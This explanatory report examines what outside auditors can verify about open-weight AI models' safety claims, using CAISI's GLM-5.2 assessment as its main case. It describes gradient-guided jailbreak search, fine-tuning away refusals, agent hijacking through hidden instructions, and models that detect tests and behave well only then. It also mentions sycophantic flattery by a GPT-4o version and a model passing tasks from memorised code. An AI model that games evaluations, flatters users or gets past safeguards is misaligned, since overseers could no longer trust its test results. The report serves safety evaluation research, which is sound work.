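# Auditing open-weight AI models from outside: what independent verification of safety claims requires

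## Open-weight models, audits and kinds of access

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral, Amazon and OpenAI have all released open-weight language models. Developers also make safety claims about the models they release, for example that a model refuses certain requests, lacks some dangerous skill, or never saw some kind of harmful material in training. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, outsiders can test such claims only through whatever access the company gives them. With an open-weight model, they can examine their own copy of the weights. Whether that is enough depends on the claim and on what else the auditor has access to.

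### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text split into short pieces called tokens and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it calculates those probabilities from the text, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), though only about 104 billion are active at a time. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a text, so unlike the weights, they change from one text to the next.

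A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights, which developers save at intervals during training. The one they publish is usually the last, and people also use the word loosely for the published files. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, sometimes on very few examples, to change its behaviour or abilities. *Quantisation* means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes the function the model computes.

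Most users only send text to an *endpoint*, a hosted service that runs the model and returns its answers. The host may be the developer or any other company with a copy of the weights. It can filter what goes into and comes out of the model, watch for misuse and ban people. These system-level safeguards are not part of the weights, so a downloaded copy has only model-level safeguards, chiefly the refusals the model learned in training.

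A closed model's weights stay on servers that its developer controls. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the final weights and sometimes other material. A *fully open* model comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can audit how the developer made it as well. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it added a technical report and parts of its infrastructure. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists fast code for one step of the computation, a communication library and tools for running AI agents at scale, but no training data. Open-weight models can also come with conditions on their use. Metro Libre reports that anyone may modify and redistribute K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement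 with Moonshot.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The most capable public models are closed, so auditors who work from downloaded weights are always examining a weaker model. Estimates of the gap depend on who measures it and how.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability. As of 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, whose weights had come out two days before, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days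 behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

Government testers have concentrated on hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in this area. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a longer exercise that simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network and might take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It gave the long exercises less weight because it had few of them, and it thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

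The narrowing may not have lasted. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and the open-weight models it tested had matched only earlier closed models. Later that July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By October Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, ranked first among open-weight models on a cyber index kept by the research group Epoch AI. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The index differs from AISI's tests, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the gap kept closing.

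For ability in general, the most careful measurement is also among the least flattering. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring and put it about eight months behind. The method comes from exam statistics. Each model *i* has an ability $\theta_i$, each task *j* has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting this to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks yields one score per model. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times as good. To find an American model on DeepSeek's level, CAISI had to go back to GPT-5.

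DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The difference lies largely in the choice of tests. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks it reported, while CAISI committed to a set in advance and included some that were not fully public. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. The post also gives a reason why private tests can overstate it. People who keep their tests private often run open-weight models through third-party hosts, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look worse than it is. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain the eight-month lag CAISI found, because CAISI ran the model itself and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

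Three months is probably the low end, and six to eight months is a safer guess where developers have not seen the tests. The gap may also widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives an estimate of nine months if American chip limits and closed developers' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs hold back Chinese laboratories.

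### Evaluation, replication, verification and audit

An *evaluation* measures what a model does under stated conditions and doesn't have to test a particular claim. The security company Irregular ran one on GLM-5.3, using the official weights. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model attempted all 13 simulated attacks without refusing and completed three of them at least once.

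A *replication* repeats somebody else's measurement to see whether the result is the same. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and got the score DeepSeek had published. *Verification* means checking whether a claim is true, which a successful replication may not settle. In this case, CAISI's other tests contradicted the impression that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was two months behind the frontier.

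Correct answers can also mislead. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the company examined. This broke no rule of the test, but anyone verifying that the model can discover flaws would have to discount those successes, or at least read the transcripts before counting them.

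In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define an *audit* as a structured evaluation of how well a model and the methods behind it meet specific criteria. Its aim is to find risks and make the system more transparent. An audit may contain any of the other three. An *outside audit* uses released material and needs no cooperation from the developer. A *developer-dependent audit* relies on access, code or infrastructure that the developer provides and can withdraw.

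A claim Moonshot made in October 2026 shows why the distinctions matter. The company said it had filtered cyber-related material out of K3.1 Pro's training data, and that this had made the model worse at hacking. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Anyone with the hardware can now evaluate K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, but replicating the 81.0% also requires Moonshot's benchmark. To verify that the filtering caused the drop, an auditor would also want access to the unfiltered version or the data.

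### Kinds of access

Casper and colleagues classify what auditors can do by the access they have. Most of the paper's terms come from software testing, but Casper and colleagues added "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box."

| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choosing | Test sets; hand-written attacks; attacks carried over from another model; automated attacks that need no gradients |
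| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens | The black-box tests, plus attacks guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, run indirectly, with no copying of parameters | The tests above, plus gradient-based and hybrid attacks, attacks on activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Everything inside the model | The same tests, plus copying the parameters |
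| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer built and deployed the model | Review of methods and training data; tests aimed at what the developer's own tests missed; use of the developer's code |

White-box access lets an auditor search for attacks far more efficiently than guessing with black-box access. Suppose an auditor wants to find a string of characters *s* that, when added to a forbidden request *x*, makes the model begin a harmful answer *y*. The best *s* is the one that makes $\log p(y \mid x, s)$ as large as possible. With black-box access, the auditor tries a string, reads the reply and tries another. With white-box access, the auditor can compute the gradient, a set of numbers that show how a small change at each position in *s* would change that probability. Text comes in whole tokens and cannot change by small amounts, so the auditor uses the gradient to pick promising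 replacements and then tests them. This method finds strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think of. Such attacks sometimes work on other models too. Casper and colleagues note that researchers had built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model.

With white-box access, an auditor can also disturb the activations directly instead of changing the input text, retrain the model to see which abilities come back, or look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model shifts its answers to suit a user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect replies and judge them. If a white-box tester finds that no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way. Queries alone can prove that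 a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule out failures unless the tester assumes something more about the model.

De facto white-box access exists because developers of closed models fear leaks. The auditor submits a computation, the developer's machines run it on the real weights, and the auditor receives the result. It is hard to decide which results are safe to return. Casper and colleagues think sharing a small part of the weights is probably harmless, whereas certain products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model.

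Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's internal test results. It is separate from this ladder and does not by itself let an auditor query the model. The amount of this access also varies widely, and an auditor learns much less from a short summary of a model than from full records of its training and testing.

Downloading an open-weight model gives an auditor full white-box access. The auditor can query the model, read its activations, compute gradients, retrain it and copy it, and the developer can neither watch this work nor take the copy back. The weights alone give no outside-the-box access, since the files contain no training data, training code, earlier checkpoints or records of the developer's tests. Casper and colleagues observe that an auditor who wants to judge an attempted fix is better off with the weights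 from before and after it. For K3.1 Pro, that would require the unfiltered version, which Moonshot did not publish.

Access can also change within days. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model became available as a hosted service and shortly before its weights were due. Because of the way that service worked, they ran only some of their tests, and their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. Once the weights were released, anyone with enough hardware could run the remaining tests.

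### The argument for independent checking

That contrast underlies a common argument for publishing weights. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that such models increase transparency and "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated" (quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied days later that he did not expect open weights to make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Researchers who worry about the risks still accept part of the companies' argument. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent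 safety research possible on a model close to the frontier, but add that the field needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

The strictest form of the argument is that when a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check the developer's safety claims without taking its word for anything. This requires four premises, all of which must hold for each claim being checked.

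1. **The published weights are the system that the claim is about.** A claim might instead describe the model together with a host's filters, or people might mostly be using a quantised copy on somebody else's endpoint.
2. **Outsiders can run the weights properly.** They have the hardware, the code and the right settings, so that their copy behaves as the developer's does.
3. **Running, inspecting and retraining the weights settles the claim.** No decisive evidence lies only in the training data, the code, the earlier checkpoints or the developer's files.
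4. **Outsiders may test the model and publish what they find without anyone's consent, early enough to matter.** The licence and the law permit the work, and the results arrive while people can still act on them.

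## What safety claims say and what would verify them

Whether auditors can settle a safety claim by examining a model's weights depends on the kind of claim. Developers make many of their claims in a *model card*, a document that describes a model and the tests they ran on it. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, is a useful example because it contains six different kinds of claims.

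One of the six safety claims is rare. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned versions fell short of "High", the level of ability at which its safety policy requires extra safeguards.

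| Kind of claim | Example from the gpt-oss card | What would falsify it | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on dangerous abilities | The released model is below High in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Performance above the threshold that does not come from memorised answers | The weights, difficult tests, a threshold stated in measurable terms |
| Tendency to behave well | It refuses plainly forbidden requests about as reliably as OpenAI's o4-mini | A clearly higher failure rate than o4-mini on the same requests | The weights, the requests, the grading method, access to o4-mini |
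| Strength of safeguards | It resists known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) about as well as o4-mini | Jailbreaks that work clearly more often than on o4-mini, with equal numbers of attempts | The weights, the attacks, the number of attempts allowed, access to o4-mini |
| Worst case after modification | Malicious fine-tuning by OpenAI did not bring it to High | A modified copy that reaches High | The weights, training code, hardware, dangerous training material, skill |
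| What the model was trained on | OpenAI filtered the training data for harmful content, reusing filters from GPT-4o | Material in the training data that those filters should have removed | The training data, or the filters and a record of what they removed |
| What tests the developer ran | OpenAI tested maliciously fine-tuned copies before the release | Records showing that the tests did not happen, or went differently | The developer's logs, test code and full results |

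Two of these claims depend on o4-mini, which nobody outside OpenAI can download. To find out whether gpt-oss refuses as reliably as o4-mini, an auditor has to query o4-mini through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI controls half of the comparison. A figure for gpt-oss alone, such as the percentage of requests it refuses from a public set, would be much easier to check.

Claims about training are often too vague to be false. In a survey of open problems, Casper and colleagues point out that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered, or how much computing power the filtering took. A developer who removed ten documents could truthfully write "We filtered the data." A true claim can also mean little for safety, because the filtering may not work. They also cite a finding by OpenAI's own researchers that one filtering method was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Outsiders can rarely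 check the training data themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

The weights help least with claims about what tests the developer ran. If outsiders replicate a published score, the developer's account of that test becomes more believable. But outsiders can't tell from the weights whether the developer ran other tests and left them out of the card. Some outside evidence exists for gpt-oss because METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing the fine-tuned copies. METR worked from material that OpenAI chose to share, including an early draft of the paper and preliminary results.

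### Why refuting is easier than confirming

If a developer says that its model never explains how to make a nerve agent, an auditor can refute the claim with one transcript of the model doing so, but can't prove it with any number of refusals. Most serious claims are about rates, though, and for those an auditor can calculate how much more testing it takes to confirm a claim than to refute it.

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The exact 95% interval for *p* runs from zero up to the value at which a clean run would have only a 2.5% chance of happening:

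$$(1-p)^n = 0.025, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

With *n* = 100 this gives 3.6%, so an auditor who sees no failures in a hundred trials still can't rule out that the model fails on one request in 28.

To test a claim that the model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, the auditor needs only an upper limit on the failure rate and can put the whole 5% of allowed error at that end. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p = 1/10{,}000$ gives about 30,000 trials without a failure, compared with about 36,900 under the two-sided interval above. If the model fails once, the auditor needs roughly 47,400 trials in total.

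Refuting the same claim can take one three-hundredth as many trials as verifying it. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing any failure in the first 100 trials would be only about 1%, so one failure in those trials is strong evidence against the developer's claim.

The 30,000 trials also support the claim only for prompts drawn the same way as those in the test. If the prompts were rewordings of fifty requests, for example, the results would mostly be evidence about those fifty requests. Ideally the auditor would sample from what people really ask, but nobody has that sample for an open-weight model, because copies run on thousands of machines that no one monitors centrally. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking how people use these models among the main obstacles to managing their risks. Even a developer that can see all the traffic may test for the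 wrong thing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports that OpenAI's own evaluations missed how far an April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered its users, to the point of affirming self-harm in some cases. It gives this as an example of tests underestimating the worst case.

Attackers look for whatever works and try repeatedly, so a claim about safeguards means little unless it gives the number of attempts. The Singapore agenda cites a competition that found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use. The security company Gray Swan runs a public tracker of such results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that it gives attackers up to 15 tries at hiding malicious instructions in content that a model processes. Within those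 tries, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the tries were independent (they probably aren't), 94.3% within 15 tries would correspond to about 17% for a single try, and a developer could publish either number for the same model.

Tests for dangerous abilities are limited more by the tester's effort than by rare events. A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and the Singapore agenda states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. An auditor who has downloaded the weights can raise the bound by giving the model tools, testing a version without refusals, or slightly altering its weights and activations. These methods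 make the auditor more likely to refute a false claim, and they make a failure to refute a claim somewhat more informative, but the result is still a lower bound. Successes can also mislead if the model is working from memory, as GLM-5.3 often was.

Clean trials are even weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise tests. If a model detects nine tests in ten and always behaves perfectly when it does, only about 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials carry any information about how it behaves in use, and the bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it detects every test, the trials provide no evidence about ordinary use. The auditor generally doesn't know how often the model detects tests, and running more trials of the same kind doesn't reveal this. A failure still counts as a failure whether or not the model detected the test.

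It is hard to say in general how often models recognise that they are being tested. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*, including experiments that compare a model's behaviour when it is told it is being monitored and when it is not. They treat such results as specific to each setup, and want anyone who reports that a model recognises tests to give the exact conditions, the number of trials and the scoring procedure. That seems right, and it applies equally to a developer who reports that its model does not recognise tests.

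### Whether a safety score measures the model

When there are thousands of transcripts to read, another language model usually grades them, and it can mistake a failure for a success or a success for a failure. The discussion so far has assumed that the grading is correct.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, tried to find out how much of a safety score comes from the model under test. In their tool, an auditor model talks to the target model, and a judge model grades the transcript from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. They ran it on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law, ten times for each combination of models. The targets included ordinary models and copies of them with their refusals removed, so there was a known difference to detect.

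The tool could distinguish ordinary models from their stripped copies. With reasonably strong auditors and judges, a randomly chosen score from an ordinary model beat one from its stripped copy at least 89% of the time for every target size. But the choice of target explained only 52% of the variation in scores that remained after accounting for the auditor and judge. The equivalent figures were 28% for the auditor and 25% for the judge. Scores also varied between runs. For ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, while the average of nine runs differed by 0.9 points.

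The weakest judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, passed or rated as less serious 44% of the cases that a frontier model had graded as severe. The figure was around 10% for judges of 35 and 122 billion parameters, and 4% when the frontier judge was checked against itself. If a judge misses 44% of failures, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 53,500 transcripts with no failure flagged, rather than the 30,000 needed with a judge that misses none. This calculation assumes the auditor knows the judge's error rate, which requires a better judge or a lot of human reading.

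A score in a model card therefore can't be replicated from the weights alone. An outsider who uses a different judge, or a more persistent auditor model, is running a different test, so the results may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Comparisons between two models on one fixed setup are more reliable, because a harsh judge lowers both scores. However, Gautam and colleagues found that the choice of auditor model could change the comparison itself. They also caution that their findings don't show that the scores track safety in real use, since they tested only whether the scores respond to the model's behaviour more than to noise. Many benchmarks have not passed even a modest statistical check. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

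### When the developer claims nothing

Developers of open-weight models often make no safety claims, which leaves outsiders nothing to refute. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most evaluation practices suit closed models and fail to account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation", which has four criteria (PE1 to PE4). They systematically reviewed evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

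The other 36 families aren't necessarily dangerous, but this finding shows how little there is for an outside auditor to verify. Casper and colleagues also found that most technical reports for leading open-weight models included no tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model, for example by fine-tuning away its refusals. They knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for measuring what models can do without their safeguards, noted that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models up to that point.

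Outsiders can test a model's safeguards even when its developer reports no results. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, and the nonprofit SaferAI ran its own tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it.

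That is useful to know, and publishing the weights made it easier to find out. But there was no safety claim to verify, so SaferAI had to decide for itself which tasks mattered and what a good result would look like, and Z.ai can reply that it never promised refusals. A claim made in advance commits the developer to a standard. Without one, outside evaluators have to supply the standard as well as the test, usually after the weights have been released and can't be recalled.

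Of the 13 companies scored in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five that release open weights did better than the eight that don't, both overall and in every area the index covers. The index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models, and it provides the best data on whether developers who publish their weights are more forthcoming in general. The December 2025 edition was still current in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it.

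Scores within the open-weight group vary widely, however. Alibaba scored 26, DeepSeek 32, and Meta was also in the bottom half. The group's higher average therefore depends on its other two members, one of which is IBM, whose 95 points are the highest score in the history of the index. Two closed developers, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 each, which lowers the closed group's average. With only 13 companies, one or two unusual scores can create an apparent difference between the groups.

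The index also misses much of what an auditor of open-weight models would want to know now. It covers neither Moonshot nor Z.ai. It scored closed models for OpenAI (o3) and Mistral (Mistral Medium 3), according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but part of the fall may come from changes to the scoring, since the researchers changed many indicators and made several stricter. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, reports that companies tend to publish results of tests for abilities and risks but say much less about their methods, outside involvement, or whether the test questions also appeared in the training data. An outsider needs those details to repeat the test.

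A common objection, which has some merit, is that small developers can't afford all this. Casper and colleagues say that testing every kind of tampering would take a prohibitive amount of computing power, since even one fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and settings. Studies that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task need human participants. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, accept that a required evaluation should give meaningful information about risk without placing an excessive burden on the developer. Irregular, whose chief executive is a co-author, lists computing power, development effort and disruption to deployment among the burdens in its summary, *Science Policy Forum Paper*.

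But the cheaper tests cost very little. At 1,000 tokens each, the 30,000 trials in the earlier example come to 30 million tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to carry out thousands of steps of fine-tuning on a model built to resist it. Designing a good test costs more than running one attack, but free software such as the Safety Gap Toolkit now covers part of that work. The reply is reasonable from a university group with a small model, but much less convincing from Alibaba or a company that can train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A developer with no testing budget can still list in the model card the tests it did not run.

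## Whether the tested model is the model people use

Even a well-designed test can fail to verify a precise safety claim if the auditor tests one system and people use another. The argument for independent checking first assumes that the published weights are the system the claim is about, but most people use open-weight models through endpoints, where somebody else has decided how to run them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of hosted models, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 had open weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Nothing obliges the companies that host a model to run it the same way.

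### What a host adds to the weights

Users interact with a *served system*, which consists of the model's weights plus a number format, a prompt template, sampling settings, a reasoning mode, any filters, and any tools the model can use. Changing anything other than the weights can still change a safety result.

Hosts have a strong reason to quantise a model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up 1.51 terabytes. Storing each one in 8 bits instead of 16 halves that. In the usual 8-bit floating-point layout, rounding changes a weight by at most about 6%, apart from the very smallest values. In a 4-bit layout, the change can be 20%. Many of these errors cancel out, but they matter when the model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply.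 If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 51% and the first word of a helpful answer has 49%, a small error can reverse the order, and the rest of the reply usually follows from how it begins. Quantisation could therefore change how a model treats borderline requests while leaving its science scores almost the same. An attack string that an auditor found by computing gradients on the 16-bit weights may also fail on the 4-bit ones.

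The prompt template turns a conversation into the single text that the model receives, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. If a host gets the markers wrong, the model receives text unlike anything in its safety training, and its refusals may become less reliable. The template also carries the system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Even an instruction about layout can affect test scores. For the mathematics tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers used a prompt from Z.ai telling the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. A tester who left out such a prompt when measuring a dangerous ability would conclude that the model was safer than it is.

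Sampling settings determine how the host picks each token from the model's probabilities. The most important is the temperature *T*. If the model gives token *i* a score $z_i$, the chance of picking it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Lowering the temperature *T* makes a model more likely to choose its most probable token, and raising it makes the other tokens more likely. A model that can only refuse or comply, and that refuses 99% of the time at *T* = 1, would comply about once in 9,800 requests at *T* = 0.5 and about once in 22 at *T* = 1.5. A developer's claim that the model fails less than once in 5,000 requests would be true at the lower setting and false at the higher one.

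Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a host or user can often switch this off. It is hard to predict whether switching it off will raise or lower a safety score. Reasoning can help a model recognize that a request is harmful or that it is probably being tested, but it can also help the model work out how to do something harmful.

Filters can make a model look both safer and less capable than it is. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,273 questions about hazardous biology. The model got 26.4% of them right, but a filter had blocked 757 of the questions. The model scored 65.1% on the rest, so the overall score mostly reflects the filter.

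Tools, and the software that lets a model use them over many steps, affect what the model can do and what it will agree to do. CAISI says its scores on one public programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in system prompts, agent software and token limits.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished assessing the model on 8 July and published the assessment on 17 July. Z.ai has since replaced the model with GLM-5.3, but the assessment is still a good example of how to control the served system, because CAISI wrote down nearly every choice it made.

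CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It did not test the model through endpoints run by Z.ai or any other company, and it warns that such tests may give different results, especially for safeguards. The security company Irregular also hosted the model itself for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

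CAISI then chose to test the model in FP8, an 8-bit number format, instead of the 16-bit original because FP8 "seems to be the version that Z.ai itself serves for users." The evidence for this was a listing on OpenRouter, which is thin support. The choice still seems right, because an auditor who wants to know what most users get should test the version they use, even if a more precise one exists.

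CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for the remaining settings. These covered the temperature and a related sampling setting, the maximum input and output lengths, the system prompt, how much the model reasons, and whether its earlier reasoning stays in its context later in a conversation.

Finally, CAISI checked its copy by rerunning two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It reproduced both scores. CAISI ran this check to rule out setup mistakes and to show that FP8 had not made the model much worse.

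The check is useful but fairly coarse. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond was 91.4%, with a standard error of 2 points, so the check could easily have missed a fault that lowered the score by two or three points. Both tests also measure ability, and Z.ai had published no safeguard scores for CAISI to reproduce. CAISI ran only the FP8 version, so its results can't show whether the rounding made GLM-5.2 more or less likely to refuse requests. Anyone could test this by running CAISI's requests on the 16-bit and 8-bit copies if CAISI hadn't kept those requests private.

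CAISI's findings about GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how it tested the model. It wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. The model still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave the model tools and ten tasks that involved building working exploits for a web browser's code, the model never refused, in runs of up to 300 turns. A developer could accurately cite the first result to show that the model refuses malicious requests, and a critic could just as accurately cite the second to show that it helps people build attacks.

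GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. It did better on agent hijacking, in which attackers hide instructions in emails or documents. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

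In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and ran GLM-5.2 without filters, as someone who downloads the weights would get it. This is a fair comparison of what each release lets people do, but it can't show which company trained better refusals into its model, because the closed models also had filters. For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed models with the filters switched off, which the public can't get.

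The same caution applies to newer results. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The paper was written for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but nothing in CAISI's findings makes the result surprising. A company that plans to host an open-weight model itself will care most about how the model behaves without filters, as Zico Kolter, chief scientist of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch (reported by iAfrica).

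### What a hosted test adds

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's endpoint and saw no refusals in offensive hacking or dual-use biology. The Next Web's article on the result doesn't mention the endpoint, so a reader who compared it with CAISI's assessment might reasonably think that one of the two was wrong.

They probably hadn't. SaferAI's tasks seem to have tested ability, which makes them closer to CAISI's exploit tasks than to its 30 openly malicious requests, and GLM-5.2 never refused the exploit tasks either. The biology results are harder to compare because SaferAI and CAISI used different questions. The systems they tested may also have differed. Z.ai controls the settings, system prompt and filters on its endpoint and can change them at any time, while CAISI's copy stays the same.

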